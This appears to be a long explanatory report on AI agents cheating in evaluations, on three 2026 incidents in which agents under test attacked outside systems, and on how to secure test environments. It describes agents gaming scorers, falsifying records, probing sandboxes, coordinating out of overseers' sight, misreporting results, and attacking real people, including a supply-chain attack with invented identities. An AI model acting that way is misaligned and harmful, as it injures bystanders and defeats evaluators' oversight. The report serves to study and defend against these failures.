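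Dreadnode's comparison of three sets of instructions provides the best evidence on whether telling a model not to cheat works. The baseline didn't mention cheating. The standard version told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the surrounding system. The severe version said that the evaluators were monitoring the run, listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Attempts to cheat fell from 33.0% of runs with the baseline to 18.6% with the standard version and 8.5% with the severe one. Passes obtained by cheating fell from 78 to 30 to 11.

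That is a large effect for a few sentences of text, and much larger than METR got from its general request to o3. The experiment can't separate the effect of the list from that of the threat. It also doesn't show how much of the first drop came from models that hadn't known that searching was against the rules.

The instructions worked better against some kinds of cheating than others. Runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which the agent probed its own sandbox for the answer went from 15 to 29 and then to 20. Seven models that had never probed the sandbox at baseline did so under the severe version. In seven runs under that version, the model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Individual models also responded differently, but most of those differences are too small to interpret because Dreadnode ran each model only once per puzzle and instruction.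 Dreadnode estimates that two runs of the same model over the 23 puzzles can differ by about four passes by chance.

Phan and colleagues also found that a reminder usually lowered the cheating rate without eliminating cheating, and that one reminder raised the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They deliberately left such reminders out of their main test. A job applicant taking a test at home knows not to copy someone else's answers, though few employers spell that out. If agents are honest only when told what is prohibited, a test that tells them will underestimate how often they cheat in ordinary use.

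A model might also behave better because it knows it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported a small experiment on two Anthropic models. Both were tested in an environment with a planted shortcut. When the prompt included an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

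peralice calls this work "very tentative", with good reason. It took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice chose that particular line because it had looked the most telling in an earlier experiment. Phan and colleagues found no such effect in the models they tested: agents that voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty cheated as often as the rest. Fable 5.2 came out later, so both results could be right.

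On peralice's own unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. If these results hold up, they would weaken the evidence from other tests of the models. Fable's lower rate could reflect better character or a better ability to recognize tests. Cheating was also easy to undercount, as peralice at first mistook some flagged runs for grader errors, then found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

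Anthropic's audit of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 points to the same problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that reviewers with access to the model's internal states concluded that in 43% of audit transcripts it treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to correct for it.

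### Three ways to score a cheated run

Suppose the agent from the hotel example attempts its repair ten times. It fixes the fault honestly four times, copies the finished repair three times and fails three times. If the evaluator counts the copied repairs as failures, the score is 4 out of 10, or 40%. If the evaluator counts them as passes, the score is 7 out of 10, or 70%. If the evaluator drops them, the score is 4 out of 7, or 57%.

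Each figure correctly measures something different. The 40% is the share of attempts that ended in an honest repair, which matters to someone who needs the work done by the rules. The 70% is the share that got the scorer's approval by any means in this particular environment. The 57% is the pass rate among attempts in which the agent did not cheat.

People usually want to know something else: how often the agent could have repaired the fault if there had been nothing to copy. Let *n* be the number of runs, *a* the honest passes and *c* the cheated ones. Let *q* be the share of the cheated passes that the agent would have achieved honestly without the shortcut. The answer is then

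(*a* + *q* × *c*) / *n*.

Counting cheated runs as failures assumes that *q* is 0, meaning that the agent cheated only where it could not have succeeded. Counting them as passes assumes that *q* is 1. Even dropping them assumes that the agent would have passed the cheated runs at the same rate as the others, which here is four in seven.

That assumption is often doubtful because agents tend to look for shortcuts when they are stuck. Dropping those runs removes the hard cases, which makes the agent look better than it is. It also means that two models with different habits are scored on different sets of tasks. It is also unclear whether to drop runs in which the agent tried to cheat and still failed the task. If the agent had also looked for a copy in one of its three failed runs, an evaluator who dropped every run with an attempt would report 4 out of 6, or 67%. The other two scores would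 not change.

Two studies give some idea of *q*. Dan and colleagues retested 351 copied passes on SWE-Bench Pro, and 237 held up, so *q* was about 0.68. If *q* were the same on the hotel task, the agent's honest ability would be about 60%.

Dreadnode's results also suggest a fairly high *q*. Without Grok 4.20, whose runs under the standard instruction were invalid, the other 21 models had 130 clean passes and 75 cheated ones at baseline, compared with 174 clean and 30 cheated under the standard instruction. The total barely changed, from 205 to 204, so the models seem to have been able to solve most of the puzzles they had cheated on without cheating.

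Kouremetis and colleagues recommend a "solve rate" that counts only clean passes, and treat it as the measure of genuine capability. Only two of GPT-5.4's ten baseline passes were clean, so by that measure cheating inflated its score fivefold. But with the standard instruction, the same model made nine clean passes, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from eight to 20. The solve rate is a good record of honest work, but at baseline it badly underestimated what both models could do. Opus 4.8 would tie for second place in the baseline ranking if all passes counted and come eighth if only clean ones did, and eighth place is surely more misleading.

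The rise in clean passes may have other explanations. Models may have cheated less visibly after the warning. The puzzles also come from competitions between 2022 and 2024, so some models may have memorised walkthroughs during training, which would leave no search in the transcript. Under the severe instruction, the 21 models made 181 passes in total, 24 fewer than at baseline, which suggests that some of the original passes depended on cheating.

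The rule for scoring cheated runs should depend on the harm a wrong score would do. A company buying a coding agent has reason to count cheating as failure, since it doesn't want copied or fake repairs. For someone judging whether a model is dangerous, the same rule can be too reassuring, because a model that took a shortcut may have been able to solve the task without it. Even counting every cheated pass as a success may give too low a score for that purpose, since an agent that spent its time on a failed shortcut might otherwise have succeeded honestly.

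### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much results can differ under the three rules. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold, and METR published the result under all three rules.

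| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate here is more than 23 times the lowest, whereas the highest score in the hotel example was less than twice the lowest. The gap is larger because a time horizon is not a simple average. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For a strong model, that point depends heavily on the few longest tasks. Counting the cheating attempts on those tasks as successes pushes the crossing point far beyond the lengths METR's tasks can measure reliably. Dropping those attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval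 reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

The 11.3-hour estimate has by far the narrowest interval, but that doesn't necessarily make it the safest one to use. The interval counts every cheating attempt as a failure, so it leaves out the possibility that the model could have done some of those tasks honestly. METR may also have missed some cheating, in which case even 11.3 hours might be too high.

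METR relied on none of the three figures. To judge the model's research ability, it used benchmark results that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and inferred that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That inference is reasonable but much weaker than a direct measurement, and it would be likely to miss a model that really had jumped ahead of the trend.

### Measuring the effect of a shortcut

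The way out of choosing a value for *q* is to measure it. Shao and colleagues define the Mislead gap as

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended),

where *S*(exploit) is the score that the agent got through the shortcut and *S*(intended) is the score on the same task without it. For the hotel task, the evaluator would delete the later version of the program and run the agent again. If it then passed six times out of ten, the gap for a copied pass would be 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. When runs simply pass or fail, *G* is the same as 1 − *q*.

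The researchers calculate a gap only if they have a suitable comparison, such as a rerun after a repair or a score on the same task without access to the answer. They had one in five cases, and the gaps ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The largest came from WildClawBench, where the scorer gave full marks to an empty submission. Another came from a test the researchers built. The agent was supposed to work out which variables in a dataset caused which others, but the environment listed them in causal order. Using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. Two more gaps, of 0.835 and 0.859, came from faults that EdgeBench's makers reported while building the benchmark.

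The Frontier Science case is the closest to ordinary use. Runs that closely followed the source paper averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. The comparison is between runs on the same tasks, so easier tasks don't explain the gap, but agents that failed to find the paper may have been doing worse in general. The other four cases involve severe faults, which people are most likely to notice and measure, so the five gaps are a poor guide to the typical one.

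The effect on a benchmark's overall score is roughly the share of affected runs multiplied by the average gap, so even a large gap has little effect if few runs are affected. When Anthropic reran its 11 leaked BrowseComp answers, three turned out wrong, a gap of about 0.27, but the overall score barely moved. On Frontier Science, about 34% of runs were affected. If the gap of 0.447 held for all of them, the shortcut would have added about 15 points to the average score.

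## What harm can an insecure evaluation cause outside the test?

When an agent cheats on a test, usually the only damage is to the score. In 2026, however, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had attacked computers or people uninvolved in the tests. The agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that its users upload and share. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members wrote the METR report with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

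The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a software vulnerability to use to break in and retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to work for days. It turned off its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks, to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

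Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. But OpenAI let them download software packages from a shared internal store, which ran on a product called Artifactory. The agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the store, and that flaws in its software let them reach the internet.

Many of the agents had gone looking because their tasks had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that in 30–40% of its tasks, the named vulnerability does not actually let anyone break in. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model had ever solved. If ExploitGym's estimate is right, models must have passed some of the impossible tasks by an unintended route. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, and the first post on the main message board was a request for help with an impossible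 task.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to read their transcripts too and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to replace the software they were supposed to attack, falsify their own records or interfere with the scorer.

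The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Some agents were trying to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used these credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's own software to start running commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

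By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them took part.

OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR believes that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlapped. Still, METR's account fits better with the fact that the agents already had a correct flag and often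 firmly believed that no honest solution existed.

The transcripts give little support to the idea that the agents thought the attack was allowed, although Fortune (2026) suggested in late July that they may not have thought of their work as cheating. Fortune quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may be right about that. But the agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that had concluded otherwise. One agent justified going ahead with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. But no agent tried to alert a person, and METR found only three to six that considered it.

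The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also harmed people who had even less to do with the test. They took over a program run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. They stored stolen material in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name. On 19 July, after Hugging Face had shut them out, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

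### The warnings before the breach

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, as a customer, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began to suspect its own agents only on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach.

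There had been earlier chances to notice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its own chronology supports the harsher reading:

- In May, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes in Artifactory and used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at around the same time.
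- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had knocked Artifactory offline, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, fixed the flaws they knew of and allowed cyber evaluations to resume on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the importance of the message board.

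By 8 July, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw.

Training had also made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed old training runs and found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards for probing its environment and for improvising ways to communicate with other agents. Some of the model's training took place while the first message board was in use, so its agents did not have to invent the idea from scratch in July.

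OpenAI now has monitors that read the agents' chain of thought and actions in evaluations and alert staff. It previously used such monitors mostly on its employees' coding agents, not on research runs. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the company made this judgment itself, in hindsight, after studying the incident closely. The alert of 27 June also gives reason to doubt that a page would have been enough, because it reached the right people, who correctly identified the source and let it continue.

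### AISI's runs of 25 to 28 July

AISI had given its agents access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, so they didn't need to find a flaw to reach it. According to the *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must, for example, find a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, but they could download tools. AISI had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers.

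In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and the other two came from a single GPT-5.6 Sol run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install. The agent proposed a change to a public open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

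An agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. The messages were on a public website, whereas agents at OpenAI had communicated through an internal service that the company could wipe.

The attempts failed, and AISI has found no real-world harm from them, though a few actions had limited effects. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected that some of it was malicious and opened it only inside an isolated system. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on someone being careful.

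On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the related runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the agents had been active since 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the runs themselves. An agent that had not used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

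AISI stresses, accurately, that this was not a sandbox escape, and that no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine or attack AISI's systems. That should not be very reassuring, because the sandbox protected the institute but, with the internet open, did little to protect anyone else.

AISI gives several causes. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training to behave as people intend) needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. This mistake cannot explain every case, because agents in other runs behaved the same way with all the instructions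 they needed.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October, AISI examines why Mythos 5 pursued the supply-chain attack and treats the model's behaviour as an alignment failure. Anthropic had already studied the same model's behaviour in an incident of its own.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, involving seven runs in total, all in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected. No prompt stated which systems Claude was allowed to attack. As in the other cases, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

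In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a real security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after being unable to abort its task.

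Nobody at Anthropic noticed any of this while it was happening. The company found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic learned of that incident about seven months after it happened in January.

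Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly written that it was in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation, at least for Mythos 5. Its researchers edited the evidence at points in the transcript and let the model continue from there. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system.

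Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task. The experiments are good evidence that the attack did not depend on the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation, but they don't establish what the model actually believed. Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

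Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads transcripts after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning misled the monitor into classifying the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably. OpenAI's claim about its own monitoring may therefore depend on how openly its agents wrote about what they were doing. An attack is easier to detect when the agent writes that it is out of scope than when the agent has wrongly concluded that the target isn't real.

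### Which failure mattered in each case

| Tester | How agents reached outsiders | Problem with the task | How the tester found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flaws in a shared internal service | Many tasks had no solution | An alert six days after the attack ended |
| AISI | Internet access that AISI had allowed | Some prompts implied that no permitted solution existed | An alert on the fourth day |
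| Anthropic | Internet access that a configuration error had left open | Prompts wrongly denied internet access and set no limits on targets | A search of old transcripts, up to seven months later |

The OpenAI case was the only one in which the agents had to find and exploit a technical gap. AISI allowed the access deliberately, and Anthropic allowed it through an oversight. A closed network would probably have prevented both cases, and Anthropic says so about its own incidents. OpenAI had intended its network to be closed, so its case is the better warning against relying on a "no internet" setting alone.

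Faulty tasks appear in all three cases, and they seem to make an attack more likely without being necessary for one. AISI's agents sometimes targeted real people when the task was solvable. The evidence that faulty tasks contribute is strongest at OpenAI, where nearly all the tasks discussed on the message board came from the unsolved fifth of the benchmark. Even there, the effect of an impossible task is hard to separate from the effect of time, because an agent with no solution to find keeps working. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the board.

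Reviewing the tasks in advance would still be worthwhile, but no evaluator can guarantee that every task in a large benchmark is solvable. Even a solvable task may look impossible to the agent if it is difficult.

### How much can anyone infer from these cases?

Some of the counts are large, but the number of independent events is small. The 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were reading each other's messages and following each other's lead, so this was much closer to one event than to 700. In AISI's tests, nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference is weaker evidence about the models than the counts suggest, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

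Anthropic's wider search suggests that such incidents are rare. It scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case as serious as the four it knew about. But most of those transcripts came from settings where an attack on outsiders was unlikely or impossible, so the search is weak evidence of how often an agent attacks when it can.

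The settings were also unlike ordinary use. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its agents compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the system prompt and harness from its commercial products. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a customer's coding assistant. It is less reassuring for evaluators, who routinely work in conditions like those of the incident. They turn off the filters to measure what a model can do, and they often test models that are not yet ready for release.

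OpenAI's agents often recognised that they were attacking a real company outside their task. AISI is uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people, according to its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The harm to people whose records a model deletes is the same either way, but whether the model recognised what it was doing matters for predicting what it will do elsewhere.

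Researchers can collect more cases safely by simulating the outside world. When Anthropic recreated an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But the two newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the results cannot show whether the models would have stopped if the target had been real.

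## How is an evaluation environment secured?

Securing an evaluation starts with a threat model, a list of what needs protecting and from whom. The agent is the main threat. The evaluator has to keep the agent away from the answers and the scorer, or a pass means little, and away from outsiders' computers, or a test can end as the ones in July did. The evaluator must also separate the runs from one another, because at OpenAI one agent's discovery soon spread to hundreds of others. The evaluator also has to keep hidden test items from developers, who could train the next model on them, on purpose or by accident.

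It is hard to keep a test secret from the model's developer, because the developer's servers usually run the model and so receive every instruction in the test. An evaluator can withhold the scorer and the reference solutions, but for the task wording it can only negotiate over whether the developer stores it. Secrecy also makes results harder for outsiders to check. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and withholding the rest. It also suggests sharing written solutions only on request, so that they are less likely to end up in training data.

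An agent can be a security risk without being hostile. After its July incident, AISI concluded that evaluators should expect a capable model to try things beyond its remit, and that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

### Checking the task and removing the answers

Before locking anything, the evaluator should confirm that an agent can pass the task without cheating. For the hotel task, the evaluator applies the known repair inside the finished sandbox, with the agent's tools, permissions and time limit, and checks that all twelve tests pass. Testing on the benchmark author's own computer isn't enough, because the sandbox may lack a component that the author assumed would be there. The evaluator should also submit the unrepaired program and an empty file, because the scorer is broken if either passes.

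Checking that each task has a permitted solution also protects outsiders. Agents at OpenAI and AISI looked beyond their tasks partly because they believed that no permitted solution existed. AISI has since promised additional checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended solution works.

Some tests have no intended solution, so evaluators cannot replay one to check that the test can be solved. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which AISI deliberately planted no attack path. If every model fails such a test, the scores don't show whether it is impossible or only too hard for those models. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed on Zero Energy, which showed that an attack was possible, but evaluators could not have counted on this in advance.

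The next step is to remove leaked answers. According to CAISI, this usually involves correcting configuration files and deleting project histories and stray files. In the hotel task, the leak is the later version of the program. Since the evaluator already has the answer, it can search for distinctive lines from that answer throughout the environment, including in stored histories that an ordinary file listing doesn't show.

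### Keeping the scorer and the records out of reach

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured what happens when an agent can reach the scorer, and the overhead of moving the scorer out of reach. The three machine learning tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences. In each task, the agent could edit the code that trained a model, and its goal was to improve the model's test score. The script that calculated the score was in the same folder as the training code.

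Researchers compared four arrangements of the test environment. In the first, open arrangement, the agent could change the scoring script, and its training code could read the test data. In the second, a clean copy of the scoring script outside the agent's folder calculated the score, so the agent's changes to the script had no effect. In the third, the training code couldn't read the test data, but the agent could still change the scoring script. The fourth combined both protections.

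The first test used a scripted attacker that always tried to tamper with the scorer and to use the test data. With the scorer and test data both unprotected, both attacks succeeded in all 120 runs for each model. Either protection alone stopped one attack completely and had no effect on the other. With both in place, no attack succeeded, though 120 runs can't rule out a true success rate of up to about 3%.

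The researchers then ran ordinary agents that were told to improve the score, with no suggestion to cheat. The agents changed the scoring script in half of the runs but never tried to read the test data. The tampering worked whenever the script was unlocked. Locking it reduced successful tampering to zero but made the median run take 25 to 31% longer.

The fall to zero is expected, because the lock takes the recorded score from the clean copy, so an edited script cannot change it. The experiment's more useful findings are that locking the scorer does not protect the test data, and that the lock's overhead is acceptable. That overhead may be lower than the headline figure suggests, since full protection added only about 2% in control runs where the agent changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to agents that keep editing and rerunning, which triggers more of the extra checks.

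It would be a mistake to quote the 50% figure as the rate at which agents tamper. The only models in the study were TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, which are tiny by current standards. Any change to the scoring script counted as an attempt, so the figure may include clumsy edits by a weak model. The rate was exactly 50% for both models, and the runs were split evenly between two versions of the agent. One version might have tampered every time and the other never, in which case the average would reflect the two prompts more than it reflects language models.

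Other benchmarks protect the scorer by restoring it. SWE-bench Verified, for example, typically resets its tests to their original state before scoring. This undoes edits to the tests, but if scoring happens on the machine where the agent worked, something else the agent left there can still interfere with it. A safer method is to score the submission in a fresh copy of the environment, as Dan and colleagues did.

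The transcript needs the same protection as the scorer, since agents at OpenAI tried to falsify their own records. Every tool call passes through the scaffold, so the harness can write the record from outside the sandbox, to storage the agent can't change. A record made inside the sandbox is weaker. Atinafu and Cohen logged file access from within the running program, which they acknowledge can miss files opened by other programs the agent starts. They recommend logging at the operating system level.

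Once the agent can't access the scorer, the evaluator can add checks that the agent doesn't know about. If the hotel's twelve tests were visible, an agent could write code that returned the correct bill only for those twelve stays. A hidden test with a stay in a different leap year would expose it. CAISI recommends held-out tests like this to catch hard-coded answers. They can't catch a copied repair, because it gives the right bill for every stay.

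### Isolating the agent

A sandbox is usually a container or a virtual machine. A container separates a program from others on the same host, but they all share the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, which makes it a stronger barrier but takes more computing power. AISI published SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure whether agents can break out of containers, and OpenAI has since seen its own agents break out of virtual machines.

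An agent can also learn a lot about its testers without escaping the sandbox. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such a leak can also make the test result unreliable, because an agent that finds a testing institute's name in its environment has a strong hint that it is being tested.

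Separating the runs means giving each one its own machine and leaving no shared place where agents can write. OpenAI had given every agent a separate sandbox, but the runs were not fully separated because all the agents could use one package store. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, which relays a commentary by Ava Callegari, describes a sandbox as more than a virtual machine. Callegari's list includes minimal permissions, divided networks, control of outgoing traffic, disposable login credentials, tamper-resistant records, and a person able to stop the run.

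Evaluators disagree most about network access. CAISI first reviewed how its agents had used the internet. They had mostly installed software packages, but on cyber tasks they had also read documentation, consulted programming-language cheat sheets and used FactorDB, a database of factorised numbers that helps with cryptography puzzles. CAISI then decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline. In cyber evaluations, it lets agents install packages and visit sites on an allow-list.

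The network has to enforce the list of allowed sites, because telling an agent to stay off other sites only works if it obeys. Taking the environment offline creates work for the benchmark's author, who must install everything an honest agent could need. If something is missing, an agent may improvise a substitute, like the counterfeit components that Dan and colleagues found.

Evaluators should publish the network setting along with the score. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading the others' transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't state a clear preference. It now wants benchmark developers to specify which resources an agent should have, so that scores on the same benchmark are comparable.

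AISI now has a similar policy. Before July it allowed open internet access in its cyber tests, although it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. After the incident it stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), posted on 1 October, announced that the institute had made all three changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and that most evaluation activity could resume. AISI describes this work as a first phase.

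AISI now requires a justification each time it allows internet access, which was previously the default. It also reports improving how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. These changes matter more than the technical controls because an outdated judgment led to the July incident, and a better firewall would not have corrected that judgment.

Even a short allow-list can be risky, because an agent may be able to write to a site it is allowed to read. OpenAI's package store, for example, was a permitted destination. For each site on the list, the evaluator should check what an agent could upload, change or send there, and who else would see it.

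### Stating rules and watching the run

Some shortcuts remain possible even in a secured environment, and the evaluator has to forbid them in the instructions. CAISI advises evaluators to state "all and only the rules that evaluators intend to enforce". Its revised prompt for CVE-Bench replaces the overly broad ban on additional information with a rule that lets the agent download and inspect the target's source code but forbids it to look up detailed analyses or attack code. A second rule requires the agent to use the specified vulnerability. Causing the same effect by other means, such as overloading the server, counts as a failure.

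A rule that nobody checks puts obedient models at a disadvantage, because they give up a shortcut that other models can still use. To enforce rules, CAISI suggests reading transcripts afterwards and discarding runs with violations if these are rare, or adding a second scorer if they are common. The second scorer is a language model that looks for rule-breaking and automatically fails the run. Discarding runs and failing them produce different scores, so the evaluator should choose one method before seeing the results.

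Clearer rules helped CAISI's LLM reviewers, which raised fewer false alarms once the prompts were accurate. In Dreadnode's comparison of instructions, clearer rules also reduced cheating, but some models cited the rule and broke it anyway. An evaluation therefore can't rely on prompt wording alone to stop an agent from attacking people outside the test.

Live monitoring is for actions that cannot be undone once a later review finds them. The monitor may be a program that watches network traffic, a language model that reads each tool call and the reasoning before it, or both. AISI wants its new monitoring to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen.

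Blocking is much more secure than flagging, because an alert helps only if people respond to it well. OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. Evaluators can make part of that decision beforehand, for example by having the system automatically suspend a run when it first connects to an unlisted address, until a person approves it. This will occasionally suspend a run wrongly. That run may then fail its task for reasons unrelated to the model's ability, so the evaluator should repeat it rather than score it.

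### Attacking the set-up before using it

Each measure so far addresses a weakness that somebody anticipated. To find others, the evaluator can examine the whole set-up as an attacker would. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues at UC Berkeley, 2026) argues that benchmark designers rarely do this. It sorts the faults behind past cases of cheating into eight classes. For each class, the table gives a question for the designer and a remedy.

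| Class of flaw | Question for the designer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | Do the agent and the scorer share an environment? | Score in a separate, fresh one |
| Answers shipped with the test | Can the agent reach the solution, in its files or online? | Remove it or block access |
| Remote code execution into the evaluator | Does the scorer run or interpret material that the agent wrote? | Run it in its own sandbox, away from the scorer |
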